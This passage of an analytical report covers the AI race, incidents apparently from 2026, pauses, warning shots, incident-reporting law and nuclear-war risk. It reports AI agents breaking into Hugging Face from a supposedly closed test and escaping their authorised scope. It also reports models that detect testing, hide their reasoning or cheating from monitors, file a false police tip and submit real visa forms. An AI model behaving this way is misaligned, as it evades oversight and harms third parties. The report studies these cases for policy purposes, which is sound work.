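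These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out laws, customers and second chances, and it assumes that teams will accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

### What an incident changes

An incident can make teams see a disaster as worse than they had thought. Enmity measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory relative to a disaster, so teams that come to see a disaster as twice as bad will behave as if their enmity had halved. In the table, this cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 67% to 42%. This reduction requires both teams to change their view. The leader's safety level depends on how badly the other team wants to win, so if only the leader becomes more afraid of a disaster, it must either keep its precautions low or let its rival win.

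People also may not slow down just because the danger is greater. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people for a game in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players whose chance of a setback could reach 90% made unsafe moves about as often as those whose chance could reach only 60%. However, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and people might respond differently to a disaster that hits everyone.

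An incident also shows rivals what the leader can do. The July attack, for example, showed every other developer some of the capabilities of OpenAI's unreleased research model. In the race model, the effect of this news depends on how far ahead the leader turns out to be. The race becomes more dangerous if the gap is small, but if it is large, the others have little to gain from chasing the leader, which can then take more precautions.

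Real competitors may not give up so calmly. In an exploratory analysis of the experiment, players who had fallen behind tended to make more unsafe moves than those who were ahead, though the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. A government that discovers it is far behind may also conclude that the prize is bigger than it had thought, which would raise its enmity.

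The race model leaves out trust that others will slow down, because each team chooses alone and cannot make promises. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that must each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

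A simplified version with invented payoffs shows why trust matters. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C. If two equal states pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 2.3. But if the other state is already racing, the danger exists anyway, and joining in brings a chance of victory. Above 2.3, it is therefore stable for both states to race or for both to pause, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. An incident that persuaded both governments that C was 3 rather than 2 would make a joint pause possible but would not by itself bring it about.

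Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. Their full model includes three other situations. When the harm from a catastrophe seems small, both states race, especially if they are nearly level. When it seems extremely large, both pause whatever the other does. In between, the leader may pause while the weaker state takes the opportunity to race.

In the experiment, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the other player in the previous round, which nearly doubled the odds. If companies and states behave similarly, one visible case of cheating on a pause could do a lot of damage.

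### Careless rivals

Carlsmith adds that when many developers can build dangerous systems, some will be less careful than others, and those who spend less on safety can improve their systems faster. Careful developers might respond by cutting back on safety too, or by releasing a system that fails their own standards because they expect a competitor's to be worse. If they keep to their standards, the most powerful systems may end up with the least careful developers. An incident that frightens only careful companies could therefore make the leading systems more dangerous.

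He warns against reading too much into such reasoning, though. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers punish those who try. He thinks the effect of competition on safety in a given industry depends on "the concrete mess of social and political reality", so an abstract model cannot settle it. Accidents are also expensive for whoever causes them. He cites estimates that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. The race model leaves out such losses, which give developers a selfish reason to be careful.

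### Pauses and delayed releases in 2026

Before the July attack, the two leading American developers had tied their caution to their rivals' behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely resembles the race model, in which the size of a leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. Its safety framework allows it to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*.

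Companies still sometimes delayed products. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. So developers were already delaying models before the attack, and not every later delay was a reaction to it.

OpenAI's summer pause has a clearer connection. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

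OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Rodriguez says outside testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security but did not settle whether Astra was safe.

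After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI stopped more of its work, and this time it also cancelled a product launch. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An earlier version of Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost an improvement rather than its main product, but the cancellation gave competitors time to catch up.

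After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests, the company stopped outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already switched from improving the models' abilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

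Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so the same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it.

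The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the papers it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there would carry legal risks, so the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But rivals have little reason to pause in response to a pause they cannot verify.

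### Calls to slow down

In late July, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The newsletter thezvi reproduced the letter the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It later had more than 1,300 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

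The letter came out after OpenAI admitted on 21 July to the attack on Hugging Face, but it is about AI systems that do AI research and does not mention the attack. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down would help. People could have held all three views before July, so the letter was not necessarily a response to the attack. Its signatories wanted government help because, according to the letter, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

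The attack's influence on Amodei is easier to show. In his September essay, he said he had changed his mind about a slowdown because of the attack and the speed of progress since the middle of the year, as AI systems helped to build their successors. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, when models could not act coherently on their own, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He now argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve safety.

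Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and negotiations with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the evaluators let others check what Anthropic is doing but do not slow the company down. Any agreement on pace would need an exemption from US competition law.

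Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. The race model gives a reason to be careful about what the evaluators publish. Reports on a company's precautions could build trust, but detailed reports on its abilities would show rivals how close the race was. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by December the companies were withholding some of the access they had promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

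Some supporters may have had commercial motives. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS in *Experts Say Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers could save billions on training and keep selling the models they have. New rules might also burden their cheaper competitors. If she is right, a developer might welcome a slowdown that all its rivals had to join, even if the July attack had not worried it.

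In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exception for safety work. But Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

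### Those who did not slow down

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the larger the winner's advantage, the worse a catastrophe has to look before both states will stop.

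Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These positions are consistent, because a company can delay a product it thinks is unsafe and still oppose rules that would slow the whole industry.

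The companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. In early October, Anthropic released a cheaper model and OpenAI began adding a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT to its paid plans, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. New products are not always more capable than earlier ones, and a cheaper model does little to speed up the race.

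Chinese reactions were also unfavourable. The state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot carried on as before, according to ChinaTalk's September podcast *ModelTalk*. Later that month, Beijing agreed to set up the AI incident channel with Washington, but it does not limit development.

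The *Global Times* had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also to widen its lead by restricting exports of chips to China. These aims can fit together, because in the race model a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The plan might still fail, because export controls may also increase enmity. If the controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and doubled China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader could still take precautions only up to a safety level of 0.4.

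A treaty would also be hard to verify. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Until inspectors can tell the difference, two governments that both wanted to pause might keep racing because neither could be sure the other had stopped.

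### Why the long-run effect is still unknown

In the five months after the July attack, the companies closest to the incidents became somewhat more cautious, while the American and Chinese governments showed little willingness to slow the race. OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that an incident can cause delay. There is no comparable evidence that the attack made a rival speed up, but outsiders could easily miss such a change because the company would have little reason to disclose it.

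Releases also lag behind developers' decisions. A model that reaches customers in October may depend on training that began well before July, so Google's autumn releases are weak evidence of how the company reacted to the attack. Anthropic's six-week delay will likewise affect its products only in 2027, and the next model might be less than six weeks late because Amodei expects the smaller research projects to recover part of the lost time.

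In the same months, AI systems also took over more of the work of AI research, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic's competitors would have moved without the attack. California's shutdown bill and the federal proposals were still pending in early December, and a law could slow developers for much longer than any of their voluntary pauses did.

How useful a short delay is also depends on what people do with it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and oversight they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Even a pause of a few weeks could have lasting value if developers use it to build those safeguards.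 If they only repair the flaw behind the latest break-in, they may lose part of their lead and still be unable to stop when a more dangerous system appears.

No leading developer is known to have lost its position because it paused, though Anthropic could be the first. Since February, its policy has no longer required it to continue a pause if Google or OpenAI moves clearly ahead.

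## How contained failures can lower later risk

To strengthen its safeguards, a developer has to know which ones are weak. It can learn this from a contained episode before the same flaw appears in a stronger system that people could not stop.

### Warning shots

Carlsmith calls misaligned power-seeking a "warning shot" when people see and correct it in a comparatively weak system. He expects most warnings to come from weaker systems because they are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will catch them, so they misbehave when a more capable system would wait. He prefers early warnings because they give researchers more time to understand and fix the problem. Developers can also try to provoke such behaviour in closed tests, which should produce the evidence without the harm. However, the July attack on Hugging Face began in a supposedly closed test, so this works only if the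 test really is closed.

Until July, sceptics could reasonably ask for an example of AI agents breaking into a stranger's computers to get a better test score. Investigators now have the records of about 1,200 agents. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. If he is right, developers have learned how their defences would hold up against most of a takeover attempt, from an attack that led only to some stolen data and a few weeks of repairs.

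Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that such evidence should arrive in time. If AI improves gradually, and if its goals really do tend to diverge from what people want, milder failures should appear well before catastrophic ones. People would notice them and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing so alarmingly. Garfinkel acknowledged that there were no examples yet. Some have since appeared among the agents of 2026, which supports his prediction that failures would show up while people could still stop them. It is not yet clear whether people will respond as he hoped.

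Carlsmith expects serious episodes to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. These would form what he calls corrective feedback loops, because the next system would enter a more cautious world. As evidence that people can hold back from a technology, he points out that countries have avoided human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Cloning is a weak precedent for learning from failure because, by his account, people rejected it mainly on ethical grounds.

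Air travel offers a closer parallel. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, for pilots at every airline. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake usually avoid a penalty for it.

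### Why a warning may not be enough

Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. A developer that penalises a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that someone would detect. OpenAI researchers saw something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it planned to cheat. It learned to hide the plan and often went on cheating. Christiano says that models still sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet count on any available remedy.

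Warnings may also become rarer without the danger becoming smaller, because more capable systems can better predict which attempts to gain power will fail, and avoid them. Carlsmith considers the possibility that the period of open misbehaviour will be very short, or will never happen. A system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should avoid getting caught. The July 2026 agents left behind a long record of messages, which shows that there is such a period but not how long it will last. GPT-6 Astra could already often tell when it was being tested.

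A fall in the number of known episodes would therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose a company has 100 episodes in one year and detects 80 of them, then detects 20 the next year. If its monitoring still catches 80% of episodes, there were only 25 in the second year, and its models have become much safer. But if the newer models evade the monitoring so well that it catches only 20%, there were as many episodes as the year before.

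Carlsmith still worries that some developers and governments will continue regardless, because they think the risk is lower or care more about the profit or advantage. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, argued in October that adversaries would continue if the United States slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Even a reliable fix might not change this if it was slow or expensive to use.

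A contained episode can also make people overconfident. NASA's engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters after several flights. The shuttle came home safely each time, and managers gradually accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. In January 1986, a seal failed during the launch of *Challenger*, killing all seven people on board. A company that has stopped 80 AI escapes might likewise conclude that it can always stop the next one.

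### What the incidents of 2026 changed

On 4 September, state legislators Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent verification. The three had written their states' AI safety laws, but not in response to the attack.

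California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and all developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. In an early test, the law did not cover the July attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

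Before New York's bill became law, a spokesman for one of its authors told the San Francisco Public Press that it could have included events that had not yet led to harm. Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its main session by the end of May, so SB 315 probably passed before the July attack.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. The extension would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, so its new position is some evidence that the attack changed what the company would accept. It may also have preferred to help write rules that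 were coming anyway.

Some members of Congress had also started before July. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill from 25 June. After the attack, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). But in November no federal law required companies to report AI safety incidents, and the reporting bills had stalled, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

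Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that puts into legal form a framework it published in June. Developers would have to test their models and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a disaster listed in the bill. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state laws on audits and incident reports, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out. It could therefore replace stronger state rules as well as fill gaps.

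The Trump administration has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
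- a committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord clearly relates to the year's incidents, since it specifically asks companies to stop their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. But it doesn't create a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both honour it and be audited to very different standards. Delo adds that it contains no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

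In October the Super Intelligence Force went further and told companies that reporting incidents was a national security duty. Reports of this demand mention no penalties and no way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Force has no legal powers, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

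The most detailed result so far is a set of ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October. The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breaks through the limits its operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent. The agencies also want reports of near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Unlike SB 53's, their definitions clearly cover the July attack.

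The attack also helped prompt Amodei's September essay and the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. An on-site evaluator with enough access could learn of an episode without waiting for the company to announce it.

The United Nations had set the schedule for its scientific panel on AI before the attack. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and asked it for yearly reports, with the first due at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The reports are supposed to inform governments without prescribing policy.

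| Measure | Under way before the July attack? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably | Yes |
| House bill on reporting dangerous activity | Yes | Not passed |
| UN scientific panel's first report | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly, as a framework | Draft only |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | No | Not passed |
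| White House accord | No | No |
| Ten federal practices | No | No |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | No | No |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | No | Only if a court makes an order |

All the binding laws in the table came before the attack, or probably did, and the measures that the attack prompted are not yet binding, partly because legislatures rarely finish a complicated law within five months. However, National Law Review expects the voluntary federal practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and they may then affect lawsuits, contracts and insurance.

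### What makes a warning useful

A useful warning does little enough harm that society can absorb it, and even a minor incident may get attention. Between May and August, an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. Yet Clayton cited the episode as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. It came after months of more serious incidents, so it may have been persuasive mainly as one more example.

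Investigators also have to be able to establish the cause. This was easy in the visa case, where the practice form had failed to load and the model found the live one. The July attack was harder, and the outside investigation left important questions open. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must keep. OpenAI told European Union authorities about the July attack, but EU rules did not require an outside investigation.

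Disclosure has to be prompt enough for others to use it. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a similar deadline would have done little to get word to the police sooner. Better monitoring might have let Anthropic tell them two months earlier.

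Companies may hesitate to report because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and who knew is also useful to anyone suing them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and changes to the company's business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The lawsuit cites losses of control that OpenAI itself had reported. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look very hard for such failures. But a company that is never penalized for negligence has less reason to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests testing legal protection for early and candid reports. Aviation's reporting system offers similar protection but excludes crimes and accidents.

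In November the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, though accounts of the purpose differ. Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Relief for victims would help companies like Hugging Face but would give AI developers no new reason to report incidents.

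Finally, the response has to deal with the cause. After OpenAI's first clean-up in early July, agents were back on the internet within days. The federal practices recommend replaying an incident against the new controls before restarting, to check that the controls would have caught it. The practices also warn against retraining a model in a way that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Carlsmith has the same worry about superficial fixes.

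After its own incidents, Anthropic built a tool that monitors a model as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The tool should prevent some break-ins, but it doesn't change the model's goals, so a model that learned to evade it could be as dangerous as before.

### Comparing the benefit with the harm

An episode's net effect on the risk of catastrophe is the risk it adds minus the later risk it removes. It adds risk through its consequences, such as a blackout, a false accusation or an abuse of emergency powers. It removes later risk when people learn from it and act. In the following illustration, all figures are invented, and the chance of a later AI catastrophe is 10% if no episode happens.

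| Episode | Risk added (percentage points) | Share of later risk removed | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a software company | 0.01 | 2% | −0.19 |
| Week-long blackout in a large city | 0.3 | 10% | −0.7 |
| The same blackout, just before much stronger AI arrives | 0.3 | 1% | +0.2 |
| Intrusion into a nuclear warning system during a crisis | 3 | 15% | +1.5 |

A larger episode may persuade more people to act, but it can't remove more than the full 10 points of later risk, and people may learn much of the same lesson from a smaller one. The risk an episode adds can keep growing with its size, especially if it involves nuclear-armed states. Beyond some size, an episode is therefore likely to do more harm than good, though nobody knows what that size is. That size would also depend on the response. If governments ignored the blackout or banned the wrong systems,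 the blackout would do harm while removing little or no later risk.

Whether a contained failure lowers later risk can depend on when it happens, even if the damage is the same. A blackout several years before much stronger systems arrive would give researchers time to find the cause and lawmakers time to require a remedy. If AI research becomes largely automated, the gap between the first serious warnings and systems that people can't control may shrink to months. Companies could still recall a product in that time, but a new safety method or an international agreement would probably take longer. An episode could also come too early. Carlsmith notes that the most worrying behaviour, acting well during testing while planning to seek power later, requires a fairly sophisticated system, so failures in much weaker ones may reveal little about it.

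## From disaster to permanent loss

An episode adds to existential risk only if something it sets off does permanent damage. Even after a war or a long breakdown of infrastructure that killed billions of people, the survivors might rebuild. Every indirect route to existential catastrophe requires this last step from disaster to permanent loss, and there is little evidence about it.

### Nuclear war

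Whatever started a nuclear war, hunger might well kill more people than the explosions. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years if it rises too high for rain to wash it out. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* how many people would starve as a result. They put the soot from six possible wars into a climate model, then fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into models of crops and fisheries. The table covers four of those wars, and its shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

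| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

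In the largest war, the air over farmland cools by almost 15°C, and by the third or fourth year crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They leave out greenhouses, seaweed and other ways of getting food in the cold. If people shared food equally around the world, wasted none of it and ate all the grain grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Much of the famine in the smaller wars would therefore come from the halt in trade as well as from the cold.

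Scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories have questioned whether so much soot would rise that high. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled a war between India and Pakistan from the first fireball to the effects on the global climate. They found only slight and brief cooling, mostly around the Arctic. An earlier university study of a similar war had predicted a nuclear winter. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two teams disagreed about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a nuclear explosion.

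Robock and other university scientists object that Reisner's team modelled a suburb with too little to burn, stopped the simulated fire after 40 minutes, and left out the heat released when moisture condenses in smoke, which would carry the soot higher. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a later study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that either side could be right. According to ZME Science, simulated fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while those in suburbs had little or no effect.

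Forest fires provide a partial check. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it, and stayed there for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a committee's review of the science, requested by Congress. It includes no modelling of its own and does not settle the dispute. It notes that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have. The committee considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's.

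*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. They disagree about whether that much soot would get there, and university scientists have generally been more worried than those at weapons laboratories. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. For now, the step from high-altitude soot to failed harvests is the best-supported part of the argument, and the amount of soot is much less certain.

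Even the worst war in the table would leave about a billion people alive. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. He gets this figure by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential.

The second number is low largely because of places like New Zealand. It is an unlikely target, the sea would moderate the cold, and its people could fish. New Zealanders might have to do without new microchips, but Ord finds it hard to see why their society would collapse. Xia's results partly support him, since Australia could still feed itself in the worst case and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Ord was also struck that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't claim it could cause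 human extinction, although the astronomer Carl Sagan once thought it could.

New Zealand is less self-sufficient than this suggests. It imports all its refined fuel, so farmers could soon run out of diesel. Planning could reduce this problem, because farms and food lorries could run on a fairly small amount of home-grown biofuel. Many refugees might also arrive by sea. *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a post on the EA Forum, still accepts that the country would be unlikely to suffer extreme crop losses or lose its technology.

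Most of Ord's 2% comes from the possibility that nuclear weapons have effects scientists have missed. The weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone described nuclear winter. A future arms race could also produce much larger arsenals.

With so little evidence, estimates can differ enormously. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another EA Forum post, puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year, around 600,000 times lower than the figure it quotes from a group of forecasters with good records. The post assumes a one-in-a-million chance that people would die out if food ran short, because mammal species typically last about a million years. One reader objected that this lifespan is for species in general, not for species that are starving.

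Another reader pointed out that when a model gives such a tiny risk, nearly all the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong. Similarly, if a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, it probably has a bug. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 6 in a trillion, but it doesn't establish which higher number to use. The claim that a nuclear war would permanently end humanity's prospects through its direct effects is conjecture.

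### Collapse and recovery

Infrastructure and institutions could collapse after a war, or after a failure much longer and more widespread than any so far. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (Luisa Rodriguez, 2020) considers whether people would then die out within a few decades. Rodriguez thinks extinction is unlikely even in the worst disaster she considers, which kills 99.99% of people and leaves about 800,000 alive.

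Survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm, and disasters rarely hit every region equally. Having many separate groups of survivors would also help. Suppose the 800,000 lived in 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all 80 would die out is 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, which would be wrong if the same cold or disease reached them all. Rodriguez's analysis suggests that even 300 survivors could eventually restore the population (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*).

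Rodriguez calls her study a first step, and it covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from the collapse. Survivors might live on for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial society. Ord told 80,000 Hours that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at about 10%, with very little evidence to go on.

History gives some reason for optimism. Civilisation arose independently more than five times, so people would probably build cities again if they lost them. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population without causing even a regional collapse. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much it depended on luck.

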